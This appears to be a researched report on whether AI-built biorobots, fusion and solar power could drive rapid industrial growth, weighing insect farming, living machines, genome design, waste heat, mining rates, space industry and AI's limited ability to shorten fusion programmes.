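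At $37 per kilogram, the cells for a 100-kilogram biorobot would cost $3,700, much less than the $30,000 robot body in Binder's central case, but they would have no shape. Growing a billion tonnes of them in a year would take about 147,000 of Humbird's plants, which would cost $48 trillion. That cost is a good reason to start with flies, which can live on dirty food without a sterile steel tank because they have a skin, a gut and an immune system.

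### Insect farms

Insect farming is the closest existing industry to the breeding stage of the proposal, and it has struggled in recent years. The French company Ÿnsect raised more than $600 million, much of it for a huge automated mealworm farm near Amiens. It sought creditor protection in 2024, and a court ordered its liquidation in December 2025. Aspire Food Group, which built one of the world's largest cricket farms in Canada, laid off most of its staff in 2024 and went into receivership in 2025.

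Others have survived, including Innovafeed, also French, which raises black soldier flies beside a starch factory and pipes in the factory's by-products as feed. It designed the plant to make about 15,000 tonnes of insect protein a year. The proposer's flies would weigh about 300 million tonnes dry, more than such a plant could produce in ten thousand years.

The insects bred well enough, but their farms had to compete with soya and fishmeal, which cost far less. European rules also stop farmers from feeding insects most kitchen waste or manure, so farmers often buy feed that chickens could eat directly. A biorobot maker wouldn't have to compete with soya, because its product would be a worker rather than feed. Housing the flies could still be expensive, since much of the failed farms' money went on heated buildings, ventilation and machines to move trays of insects.

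### Living materials

Some materials contain living cells that help build or repair them. In 2020, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder mixed sand and gelatin with photosynthetic bacteria. The bacteria produced a chalky mineral that hardened the mixture into a brick about as strong as weak mortar. When the researchers cut the brick in half and added fresh sand, gelatin and nutrients, each half grew into a whole brick. After three rounds of splitting and regrowth, they had eight bricks.

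Each round took about a week, which would be fast for a factory doubling itself, but the researchers supplied the moulds and nearly all of the new material. Only about a tenth of the bacteria were still alive after 30 days, and they needed humid air. In 2025 a group at Montana State University made a similar material from fungal threads and bacteria, and its cells lived for at least a month. These materials could reduce cement use or heal small cracks, but they don't move, and most of their bulk is sand or mineral.

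Printing soft tissue is harder because the cells need a constant supply of oxygen. Stanford University reports that printers can now lay down about 200 million cells per millilitre, close to the density of a living organ. One of its laboratories prints channels through a paste of heart cells so that liquid can reach them, and the tissue starts to beat. The same laboratory can grow billions of heart cells every two weeks, and each billion fills one teaspoon at the printer's density.

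### Machines made from cells

The best-known living machines are xenobots, which scientists at Tufts University and the University of Vermont first made from frog cells in 2020. A computer program tested thousands of body shapes in simulation, and a biologist built the best ones by hand under a microscope. Other groups grow muscle on a soft frame, which bends when the muscle contracts.

| Machine | Living part | Size | Endurance | What it did |
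|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic ray (2016) | Rat heart cells | 16 mm | Six days near full speed | Followed light around obstacles |
| Xenobot (2020) | Frog skin and heart cells | Under 1 mm | About a week without food | Walked across a dish and pushed pellets |
| Robotic fish (2022) | Human heart cells | Under 2 cm | 108 days | Swam by itself |
| Anthrobot (2023) | Human windpipe cells | Up to 0.5 mm | 45 to 60 days | Swam, and helped damaged nerve cells grow across a gap |
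| Robotic hand (2025) | Human muscle | 18 cm | Tired after ten minutes | Made a scissors gesture and moved a small plastic tip |

The hand, from the University of Tokyo and Waseda University, is by far the largest, but most of it is plastic. Each of its muscles pulls with about 8 thousandths of a newton, enough to lift less than a gram. Holding up a 10-kilogram load takes about 100 newtons, more than 12,000 times as much. The team made the muscles by rolling thin strands into a bundle, because the middle of a thick strand dies for lack of oxygen. The hand works only while it floats in liquid. Muscle in animals performs much better, but it grows together with blood vessels, nerves and tendons, and no laboratory can yet build all of those at full size.

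Xenobots can also copy themselves in a limited way. In 2021 the same scientists put some in a dish with loose frog cells. The swimming xenobots swept the cells into piles, and within five days the larger piles became new xenobots. The process usually stopped after one or two generations, and a better body shape extended it to four. Like slime mould cells, the loose cells came together into a moving body, but one that evolution never produced. Xenobots don't eat or grow, and the scientists had to supply every new cell from frog embryos, so the total mass of living tissue did not increase.

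Engineers are better at steering living animals than at building them. In 2025 a team from Singapore took cockroaches with electronic backpacks to Myanmar to help search buildings that had collapsed in an earthquake. The backpack steers the insect by stimulating its sense organs, and the insect's own nervous system controls the walking. The proposer's remote control could work the same way for movement, but making an animal use a spanner would require much finer control.

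### Writing and designing genomes

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which biologists measure in bases, the letters of the genetic code. Several teams have rewritten the yeast genome, which has about 12 million bases. They announced the last of its 16 chromosomes in January 2025 but had not yet combined them all in one cell. Later that year, scientists in Cambridge, England, described a bacterium with a rewritten genome of four million bases. They had made more than 100,000 changes to free up parts of the genetic code for new uses, and the bacterium grew about four times more slowly than the original. A similar slowdown in engineered flies would stretch the proposer's 100 days to more than a year.

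Both projects edited genomes that already worked. In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported the first working viral genomes designed by AI. They used Evo, a model trained on natural DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text, to design variations on a virus that infects bacteria. The virus has about 5,400 bases and 11 genes. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 worked.

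A fruit fly's genome is more than 30,000 times as long as that virus's, but length is the smaller difficulty. A virus uses its host's machinery to copy itself, so the model never had to design anything that eats, moves or grows. The team could also test hundreds of designs at once and see the results within hours. An animal develops from one cell through millions of interactions between cells, and its DNA doesn't directly describe the finished body. Biologists usually have to grow the animal to learn what a new genome does.

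Bioengineers don't understand even the simplest cells. Stanford University points out that the most closely studied microbes still need more than seventy genes whose purpose no one knows. There are also no general AI models of cells comparable to those that predict protein shapes. Bioengineers therefore work by trial and error and can't give a firm date or price for a new organism.

A biorobot's designers could avoid some of this by altering an existing animal. Biologists have known for decades that changing a single gene can make a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be, so some body parts behave like modules. The company eGenesis has made pigs with 69 genetic changes, and surgeons have transplanted their kidneys into people. But the legs the fly grows are ordinary ones, and the pig is normal except that its organs provoke less of an immune reaction. Turning either animal into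 a worker with hands would require new bones, muscles and nerves that develop together, and no one has published a method for designing them.

### Biological materials against steel, copper and silicon

Biological materials are stronger than people often assume. The table gives typical tensile strengths in megapascals (MPa). Tensile strength is the pull a material withstands before it breaks, and one megapascal is roughly the weight of 100 grams hanging from each square millimetre.

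| Material | Tensile strength | Strength for its weight, compared with steel |
|---|---|---|
| Structural steel | 500 MPa | 1 |
| Pine, along the grain | 100 MPa | 3 |
| Bone | 140 MPa | 1.2 |
| Spider silk | 1,100 MPa | 13 |
| Manufactured diamond film | 230 to 410 MPa | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The diamond figures come from a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that flesh is much weaker than diamond because forces like static cling hold proteins together, and that evolution can't easily reach better designs because it changes organisms one small step at a time. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, makes the same case. It puts the forces that fold proteins at no more than a tenth of the strength of diamond's bonds, and possibly less than a thousandth.

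bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a forum post, replies that this confuses the strength of a chemical bond with the strength of an object. Large objects usually break because cracks spread through them, so their structure matters more than their bonds. Wood and carbon fibre both resist cracking by setting strong fibres in a softer material. A perfect diamond crystal would be extremely strong, but the real films in the table broke at a lower stress than good steel.

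Yudkowsky also suspected that enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, could make diamond if evolution had found the right combination. bhauth answered that each carbon atom in diamond bonds to four others, and that adding the fourth requires fragments so reactive that an enzyme can't hold them steady. One commenter with a chemistry background suggested possible routes but came to agree that all would be very hard. Bone uses calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water, so the body can carry them where they are needed.

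They also disagreed about why wheels are rare in organisms. Yudkowsky argued that wheels rarely evolve because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other. But several molecular machines do rotate, and bhauth gave a simpler explanation, that animals lack large wheels because blood vessels can't cross a joint that keeps turning.

bhauth had the better of the argument about existing materials. Yudkowsky's wider point, that a designer could beat evolution, survives in part. One commenter observed that a material with the right fine structure can come close to the strength of its bonds, as spider silk does, and bond strength then becomes the limit. For biorobots the dispute matters little, because bone and muscle are already strong enough to dig and carry.

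Heat is a more serious weakness. Most animal tissue dies within minutes at about 50 °C, and wood chars at around 250 °C. Steel keeps roughly half its strength at 550 °C, so power stations can use it to hold hot steam. Poor electrical conductivity is an even greater weakness. Copper conducts electricity nearly 100 million times as well as blood does. The best biological conductors are the tiny fibres that carry current in cable bacteria, which live in mud, but copper conducts about 30,000 times as well as a typical fibre. A power line made of these fibres would need to be more than five metres thick to match a copper wire three centimetres across.

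Some organisms make silica, a compound of silicon and oxygen, and some sea sponges grow fine glass threads from it, but organisms don't make silicon itself. Getting silicon out of silica takes a furnace at nearly 2,000 °C. Chip makers then need the silicon almost perfectly pure and in a single large crystal, which they pull from a melt at more than 1,400 °C. No known enzyme can extract silicon from silica, purify it, or form it into such a crystal.

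### Could biorobots build the factories instead?

Under the proposer's plan, biorobots would build ordinary factories. This is far more plausible than growing a chip, because humans are animals and they built every existing chip factory. A biorobot with good hands and an AI to guide it could, in principle, do whatever a construction worker or machine operator does.

The proposer also imagined biorobots assembling city-sized factories overnight, then rebuilding them as faults appeared. More workers can't speed up construction that much. TSMC's Arizona site had about 12,000 construction workers a day at one stage, so ten million biorobots could staff more than 800 such sites. They could build many factories at once, but each would still take a long time. Concrete normally takes about four weeks to reach its full design strength, and a modern chip takes about three months to pass through the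 production line.

Equipment would run short before labour did. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it has been selling fewer than 50 of its most advanced type a year. Each has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Biorobots would first have to copy those suppliers and their tools, starting with no tools of their own. In Binder's model, machine tools and steel already limit growth when energy is free, and more labour wouldn't remove that limit.

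Living workers are a problem inside a chip factory because they shed particles. A walking person sheds millions a minute, and one in the wrong place can ruin a chip. Manufacturers therefore move the silicon in sealed boxes that hang from automatic carriers, and people mostly repair the machines. Biorobots would be more useful for digging foundations, laying cables and mounting solar panels. Fusion plants also need plenty of this kind of work, but once a reactor had run, radiation would keep biorobots away from it, just as it would people.

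Mining already uses organisms without redesigning their bodies. Miners pile up low-grade copper ore and wet it with acid, and bacteria help dissolve the metal. By common estimates, this produces 10 to 20 per cent of the world's copper. Each heap takes months or years, but the process needs little energy and no furnace. Better microbes for such jobs seem much closer to being built than an animal that can drive an excavator.

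### Computing with living cells

The proposer also raised the possibility of growing computers from living tissue. The best argument for this is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Binder's central estimate, a server with eight B300 chips would do the work of about a hundred people on 27 kilowatts, or 270 watts per person, which would make a brain about 13 times as efficient. But Binder's estimate is so uncertain that the brain could be anywhere from somewhat less efficient than the chips to a thousand times as efficient.

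Laboratories can keep only tiny pieces of brain tissue working. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game *Pong*. Electrical signals to the cells indicated the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed. Rallies grew longer within five minutes, though the cells still played badly.

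A year later, researchers at Indiana University used a ball of brain tissue to tell eight people's voices apart. They converted recordings into electrical pulses and trained an ordinary computer program to interpret the tissue's responses. Accuracy rose from 51 to 78 per cent. The tissue did some useful processing, but the program made the final decision, and much simpler software does the task better.

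In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer that contains living human neurons and keeps them alive for up to six months. A rack of 30 uses up to a kilowatt, or about 33 watts per computer. Each computer has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. It still uses more power than the whole brain, and more than 100,000 times as much per neuron. Most of that power goes to the pumps, heating and electronics that keep the cells alive and read their signals.

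Larger pieces of tissue would spread that cost over more cells, but they would need blood vessels. Each piece would also have to learn every skill separately, because no one can copy what one dish of neurons has learned into another. A trained AI model, by comparison, can be copied to a million chips in hours. The tissue's skills are also lost when its cells die. Biological computers might help researchers study the brain or test drugs, but they are a poor substitute for even a slow chip factory.

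Storing data in DNA is more practical, although it isn't computation. In 2018 an American chip-industry research group made DNA storage the first step in a twenty-year plan for growing computers. In April 2025 the US Library of Congress asked companies to propose ways of storing a terabyte, about as much as an ordinary laptop holds, in synthetic DNA.

### What specialists expect without advanced AI

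There appears to be no specialist forecast for biorobots. The chip-industry plan, which covers the twenty years to 2038, is one of the few plans that deal with growing complex machines. Stanford University estimates that learning to grow computers and many other products might take $100 billion of well-managed research over twenty years, but says no such effort has begun. It hopes that biotechnology will spread over the next two decades as personal computers did, with small local producers making medicines and materials. It also expects scientists to soon announce the first artificial cell that can grow, divide and evolve. Such a cell would be a landmark for biology, but still very far from a working animal.

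Economic forecasts for biotechnology are optimistic by ordinary standards. The consultancy McKinsey suggested in 2020 that biological manufacturing could eventually supply about 60 per cent of the physical inputs to the world economy. It expected biotechnology's economic impact to double roughly every seven years, in line with the industry's past growth, whereas the proposer's flies would double more than 1,200 times in that period.

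The record of genome writing gives a rough idea of the pace of progress. Scientists made the first cell with a synthetic genome, of about a million bases, in 2010, and had written yeast's 12 million by 2025. The length they could write therefore doubled every 4.3 years. If that trend continued, they could write a genome as long as a fruit fly's in about 2042 and one as long as a pig's in about 2059. Funding could change those dates a good deal. The Wellcome Trust's project to develop tools for writing human chromosomes started in 2025 with only £10 million. Writing a genome is much easier than knowing what to write, and there is no comparable trend for design.

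In the forum debate, the critic who had questioned the designs doubted that humanity without AI would make a biorobot cheaper and faster than ordinary robots within 200 years. Another participant agreed that humanity wasn't on course to do so, mainly because the population will shrink. But they put the odds at more than 90 per cent within 100 to 200 years if the number of researchers grew as fast as the number of AIs might and governments relaxed their rules. These are two people's guesses, and neither explained their numbers. Both allowed far more time than anyone expects metal robots to need.

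## Where would growth on Earth stop?

Waste heat would limit fusion-powered growth long before fuel did. After fewer than five doublings from today's level, energy use would release enough heat to warm the planet by about 0.8 °C. Solar power adds less heat for each watt of electricity, but it needs a large area of land or sea. Either source would also need metals faster than miners have ever supplied them.

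### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a motor or runs a chip. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that the world's energy use in 2022 averaged 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters today outside large cities. Replacing coal with fusion would end coal's carbon emissions but not this heat, because both release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

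The Earth's surface measures 510 trillion square metres, so 510 terawatts (TW) of heat comes to one watt per square metre. People now use about 20 TW from all sources, and 4.7 doublings would raise that to 510 TW.

Climate scientists usually express the planet's sensitivity as the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.9 more watts per square metre. The best estimate is 3 °C, or 0.77 °C for each extra watt per square metre, according to the *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The panel's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, cited in *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026), gives 0.6 to 1.0 °C for each extra watt per square metre. A comparison of satellite data with 37 climate models, in CICERO's *Observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, makes the lower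 half of that range less likely.

| Heat released | Doublings from today | Watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 °C |
| 510 TW | 4.7 | 1 | 0.8 °C |
| 1,280 TW | 6 | 2.5 | 1.9 °C |
| 5,120 TW | 8 | 10 | 7.7 °C |

This would add to the warming from greenhouse gases, which had reached 1.37 °C by 2025, according to Imperial College London's *Earth's climate continues to warm as heat accumulation reaches record levels*. The last row is the least certain, because sensitivity may change as the planet warms. Balbi and Lingam's own formula gives only 0.3 °C per watt, but it leaves out the feedbacks that amplify warming, such as extra water vapour and melting ice.

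Some writers use the boiling of the oceans as the limit. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that this would take about 220,000 TW, which is 13.4 doublings from current energy use. He assumes that superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35 per cent a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast. He estimates that energy use would reach the limit in 26 years, but this leaves out the factor of 0.9. Including it gives 30 years.

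Growth would have to stop well before the oceans boil. Balbi and Lingam cite models in which rapid warming of 6 °C could collapse the world's biodiversity. At 0.77 °C per watt per square metre, about 4,000 TW would cause that much warming, nearly six doublings of power use before the oceans boil.

If energy use doubled as fast as the number of robots does in the middle case of Forethought's model, it would reach 510 TW in less than four years. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so most of the damage would appear after industry had grown well past that level. But waste heat stops when the power stations stop, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

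### Why solar panels add less heat

Most of the sunlight a solar panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel heats the planet only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this adds at most about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, assuming panels that turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Real panels convert about a fifth of the sunlight, so they darken a larger area and add more heat for each watt of power.

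The table assumes an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and panels that reflect a tenth of it. The fusion figure is based on ARC, which would release about 1,100 megawatts of heat to supply 400 megawatts of electricity.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fusion plant like ARC | 2.75 watts |
| Panels on bright desert | 1 watt |
| Panels on grassland | 0.5 watts |
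| Panels on open sea | About 0 |

A desert panel therefore adds roughly as much heat to the planet as it produces in electricity. Fusion would add much more heat for the same amount of electricity. More efficient panels, or panels on surfaces that are already dark, would increase the difference.

### The land ceiling

Solar panels covering 5 per cent of the world's land, an area slightly smaller than Australia, would produce about 300 TW of electricity at 20 per cent efficiency, nearly 90 times today's supply. This estimate assumes no gaps between the panels and an average output of 40 watts per square metre of land. Present solar farms leave space between rows and often average closer to 10, which would cut the total to about 75 TW.

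There is more room for solar panels at sea. With real panels and average sunlight, 2 per cent of the oceans would supply about 290 TW, and a hundredfold increase in energy use would need 14 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that the sunlight on less than 2 per cent would be enough for that increase, but it counts all the sunlight, at 500 watts per square metre, rather than the electricity panels would make from it. Nobody has built floating panels that could survive the open ocean on that scale.

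Fusion needs hardly any land, and its fuel is almost unlimited. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the deuterium in the oceans would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. Fusion plants that burn tritium also use up lithium. Releasing 510 TW would take roughly 860,000 tonnes of lithium a year, more than three times what the world now mines, but seawater contains thousands of times more than the known reserves on land.

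Most of this fuel could not be used on Earth because of the heat it would release. If people accepted one extra watt of heat per square metre, fusion alone could supply only about 185 TW of electricity. If the world already had 300 TW of solar power, fusion could add about 60 per cent to that supply if the panels were at sea, but only a quarter if they were in deserts, because desert panels would already have used much of the heat allowance.

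Nachtrieb and Smith ran a simulation in which growing AI demand exhausts the deuterium by 2200. Energy use in the simulation grows 15 per cent a year, so by then industry would be releasing more than 400,000 times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. The simulation leaves out the climate, so it shows how quickly exponential growth can consume a fuel but not how much of it people could burn on Earth.

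### How many biorobots could fusion feed?

The person who proposed biorobots suggested that fusion might let them grow "well past the mass of billions of humans". Each 100-kilogram biorobot needs about 100 watts of food at rest and perhaps 300 watts if it works hard all day and night. Making that food from electricity at 25 per cent efficiency takes four times as much electrical power.

| Electricity used to make food | Biorobots at rest | Biorobots working hard |
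|---|---|---|
| 3.4 TW, all of today's supply | 8.5 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 18.5 TW, a tenth of the fusion ceiling | 46 billion | 15 billion |
| 185 TW, the whole fusion ceiling | 460 billion | 150 billion |

The claim holds, since a tenth of the fusion ceiling would feed 15 billion working biorobots, which together would weigh more than three times as much as all the people alive today. But the claim depends on electricity, which need not come from fusion. Solar panels could feed even more biorobots for the same warming, and a hectare of them could make at least ten times as much food energy as a hectare of grain.

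Forethought's limit of 100 trillion humanoid robots is harder to defend. At 100 watts each, they would use 10,000 TW, which Hadshar and Davidson describe as 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would have to cover half the planet to supply that much power. The 300 TW from 5 per cent of the land would run three trillion robots, five doublings short of the limit, and leave no power for their factories. If fusion supplied the 10,000 TW, the heat would make much of the Earth uninhabitable.

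According to a footnote in the same note, the planet would overheat if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. Heat would become a problem much earlier, since one watt per square metre is only 0.4 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

### Ore and the rate of mining

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each megawatt of solar capacity requires 5.5 tonnes of copper. Panels with an average output of 300 TW would have a peak capacity of about 1,500 TW, so they would need about 8 billion tonnes. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's copper resources at 6.6 billion tonnes, including deposits that geologists expect but have not yet found. But they argue that the Earth's crust holds thousands of times more copper, and that better technology will probably use less of it or replace it.

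Replacing copper with aluminium looks more promising than extracting copper from common rock. Producing copper now takes about 50 megajoules per kilogram. Extracting it from ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much, in which case getting all 8 billion tonnes would use the panels' entire output for between four and forty years.

The rate of mining could slow growth even where the total supply is ample. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so producing the 8 billion tonnes needed for the panels would take 360 years at that rate. Building the panels in ten years would require mining copper 36 times as fast. Each doubling of industry also needs about as much new metal as all the earlier doublings combined.

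Like Hadshar and Davidson, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to overcome shortages as they have before. They add that it is hard to find a valuable mineral whose reserves have ever run out, and that mineral prices overall have not risen steadily. This is good evidence that shortages lead people to look for substitutes and new deposits, but weaker evidence of how quickly they can find them.

Past growth was slow enough for these responses to work. A new mine often takes more than 15 years from discovery to production. Over 15 years, world output grows by about half at 3 per cent a year, but it would grow more than 30,000-fold if it doubled every year. Robots could build the mine much faster, and AI might find the ore sooner, but they would have to shorten the whole process to months.

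Recycling would help much less when demand grows very fast than it does now. If copper stays in use for 30 years, old equipment can supply up to 41 per cent of current demand when demand grows by 3 per cent a year, but only about a billionth when demand doubles every year. Short-lived equipment, such as Binder's one-year solar panels, would return its materials much sooner.

### Phosphorus and water

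Every living cell needs phosphorus, and no other element can replace it. A 100-kilogram biorobot with bones would contain about a kilogram of it, so the 460 billion biorobots at the fusion ceiling would hold 460 million tonnes. That is about 5 per cent of the phosphorus in known reserves, but 23 years' worth of present fertiliser production. Since animals excrete most of the phosphorus they eat, the feed plants could recycle it once the population stopped growing. Metal robots would avoid this limit.

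Water limits biorobots mainly if they eat crops. At 100 watts, each would need about 200 kilograms of grain a year, which takes around 300 tonnes of water to grow. Feeding 460 billion of them would take more water than falls on land as rain each year. Using electricity to grow bacteria in tanks takes far less water, so the largest populations would have to live on food made this way.

Fusion plants also need water for cooling. At the ceiling of 510 TW, about 325 TW would be released at the plants as waste heat. Removing it by evaporation would take some 4,200 cubic kilometres of water a year, roughly as much fresh water as people now take from rivers, lakes and wells. Most of the plants would therefore have to be on the coast and use seawater. Solar panels, by contrast, need very little water once they are built.

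### Moving industry into space

Industry that uses its energy in space doesn't heat the Earth. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests starting with AI data centres, which makes sense because they exchange only data with their customers. They would run on sunlight, which is almost constant in a suitable orbit. A square metre of solar panel there produces about seven times as much electricity a year as one on the ground.

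Equipment in orbit is hard to cool, even though space is cold, because a vacuum is a good insulator and heat can escape only by radiation (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*). According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a study of how to detect distant computers, a flat radiator facing away from the sun sheds about 2σT⁴ watts per square metre from its two sides, where T is its temperature above absolute zero and σ is a physical constant. At 27 °C this is about 920 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. It would need more than three times that area of solar panels, which makes power a larger part of the job than cooling.

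Launching everything would be harder. Suppose the panels, radiators and chips together weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic. One terawatt of computing would then weigh 10 million tonnes and need 100,000 launches carrying 100 tonnes each. Spread over one year, that is about 270 launches a day, nearly as many as the world now makes in a year.

Zhu and Zhu add that an orbital data centre must keep more heat off the Earth than its launch releases. A large methane-fuelled rocket burns roughly 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it carries to orbit. A data centre weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt would offset the heat from its launch in about two months.

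Lunar factories like the one in NASA's 1980 study could avoid most of the launches by using local rock. Biorobots are poorly suited to space because they need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures, and the Moon has very little of the carbon and nitrogen in their bodies. Sending the energy back to Earth would not solve the heat problem, because power beamed down from orbit turns into heat here just as fusion power does.

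Expanding into space would greatly extend growth but not make it endless. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar farms capturing a thousandth of the sun's output at 10 per cent efficiency would supply over a billion times today's energy. But energy use would equal the sun's entire output after only 44 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that, growing at 15 per cent a year, it would reach that level about 130 years after the oceans boiled. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would profit from a move into space, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

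### Limits that governments choose

People would probably want to stop before reaching a physical limit. If governments kept total warming to 2 °C and greenhouse warming stayed at its 2025 level, the remaining 0.63 °C would allow about 420 TW of waste heat. A 1.5 °C limit would allow less than 90 TW, about two doublings from today.

They could enforce such a limit with a price on heat, as some now put a price on carbon. A commenter under Forethought's note feared that cheap production would let people do far more environmental damage, and suggested charging for it. A heat tax would be fairly easy to collect because large power stations are hard to hide. A fusion plant would pay nearly three times as much tax as a desert solar farm with the same output, and orbital data centres would become more attractive. Mining waste and polluted water would need separate charges.

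Abundant energy could also help offset the warming from its own waste heat. Capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air takes about 7 gigajoules with present designs. Removing a trillion tonnes would therefore take as much energy as the world now uses in 11 years, or as much as it would use in five months at 510 TW. That would offset roughly one watt per square metre, if engineers found somewhere to store the gas. Reflecting an extra 0.3 per cent of incoming sunlight would have a similar effect, but it could change rainfall, and the warming would return if the reflection stopped.

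Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will reduce waste heat by making the rest of the economy more efficient. They describe one future in which society keeps the energy savings and another in which it uses the saved energy for more computing until heat stops further growth. They give no measurements of how large the savings would be. Even if AI halved all present energy use, one doubling would return it to its present level.

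MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that any limit would need wide agreement, because a country that ignored it could soon have most of the world's industry. If a country that now uses 1 per cent of the world's energy could double its use every year, it would reach 510 TW by itself in just over 11 years. It would keep all the profits while the whole world shared the warming, so other countries would have to act within a few years, before most of that warming had appeared.

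## How much could advanced AI shorten the wait?

If building and testing take up ten years of a 15-year fusion programme, AI that did research a hundred times as fast as people would still need about ten years to finish it. To finish much sooner, it would also have to avoid failed designs, test several prototypes at once or build them with fast robots. The person who proposed biorobots expects AI to speed up biology far more, by replacing most experiments with simulation. But nobody can yet simulate an animal, and AI models of single cells are still poor at predicting changes that weren't in their training data.

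### Thinking time and physical time

Part of any development programme is thinking, which includes analysis, design and writing software. The rest is physical work, such as building machines, running them and waiting for results. If AI speeds up only the thinking, then

total time = thinking time / speed-up + physical time

If a fusion programme needs 5 years of thinking and 10 years of building and testing, AI that speeds up the thinking a hundredfold cuts that part to 18 days, but the programme still takes slightly more than 10 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after an engineer who argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up only part of a program.

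| Thinking time and physical time | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years and 10 years | 12.5 years | 10.5 years | 10.1 years |
| 10 years and 5 years | 10 years | 6 years | 5.1 years |
| 14 years and 1 year | 8 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |

In the top row, a tenfold speed-up gives nearly all the possible benefit. Beyond that, the split between thinking and physical work matters much more than the speed of the AI. The split of 5 and 10 years is only an example, but SPARC's history is similar. Commonwealth Fusion Systems started in 2018 (Fortune, 2026), broke ground for SPARC in 2021 and expects to run it in 2027, so construction takes about six of the nine years.

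The formula overstates how much AI could shorten the wait when thinking and building overlap. If engineers design one part while builders assemble another, faster design may not finish the project any sooner. But if better thinking makes some of the building unnecessary, the formula understates the effect.

### Cutting the physical part

Suppose the ten years of physical work go into two machines, an experiment and then a power station, each taking three years to build and two to test.

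| Change | Physical time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Robots build twice as fast | 7 years |
| Simulation makes the experiment unnecessary | 5 years |
| Both | 3.5 years |

With both changes and a hundredfold speed-up in thinking, the 15-year programme would take about three and a half years. Testing would take up two of those years, so even faster robots would help little.

Building several prototypes at once also saves time. If each design has a 30 per cent chance of working and each attempt takes five years, trying one at a time takes about 17 years on average. Trying five at a time raises the chance of success in each round to 83 per cent and cuts the average wait to six years, but requires about six prototypes on average instead of 3.3. The time saving depends on the designs failing for different reasons. If all five use the same steel and neutrons ruin it, the extra prototypes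 are wasted.

Money could pay for many such attempts. Fusion companies once said they needed $77 billion for their pilot plants, about what America's biggest technology companies are spending on AI computing every six weeks in 2026. Once there were enough robots, they could work on all the sites day and night.

Some tests are hard to speed up, however much money is spent. Testing a reactor wall meant to last five years takes five years at the normal rate of neutron exposure. A stronger neutron source could deliver the same dose sooner, but someone has to build it first, and metal may respond differently to rapid damage. Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, calls materials the "most intractable obstacle" to fusion. A laboratory MIT launched in 2025 combines basic materials research with large-scale testing.

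### Controlling the plasma

AI's clearest success in fusion so far is in controlling plasma. Disturbances can grow within a few thousandths of a second, while a human operator takes seconds to respond, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*. Conventional controllers are fast enough for many tasks, but engineers must tune them for each kind of experiment. Google DeepMind instead used reinforcement learning to build a controller for TCV, a Swiss tokamak. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns which ones score best.

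Most later AI tools did only one job each, such as suppressing one kind of instability (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). A power station would have to do all these jobs at once. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a system that runs several AI models together. It checks the measurements, passes them to the models, chooses a response and limits the commands to a safe range.

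The team tried PACMAN in five experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. One experiment dealt with tearing modes, in which the magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a pattern that leaks heat. When the predicted chance of a tearing mode passed 10 per cent, PACMAN aimed a microwave beam at where the mode would form. At 20 per cent, it added a second beam. The five models took between 0.2 and 15 milliseconds to run, and the whole cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds.

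PACMAN is still too slow for the fastest failures, in which the plasma jumps up or down in less than a thousandth of a second. If two of its controllers send conflicting commands, it carries out neither. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command. Experiments on DIII-D also don't test how to control a plasma that is kept hot by fusion itself, as ARC's would be.

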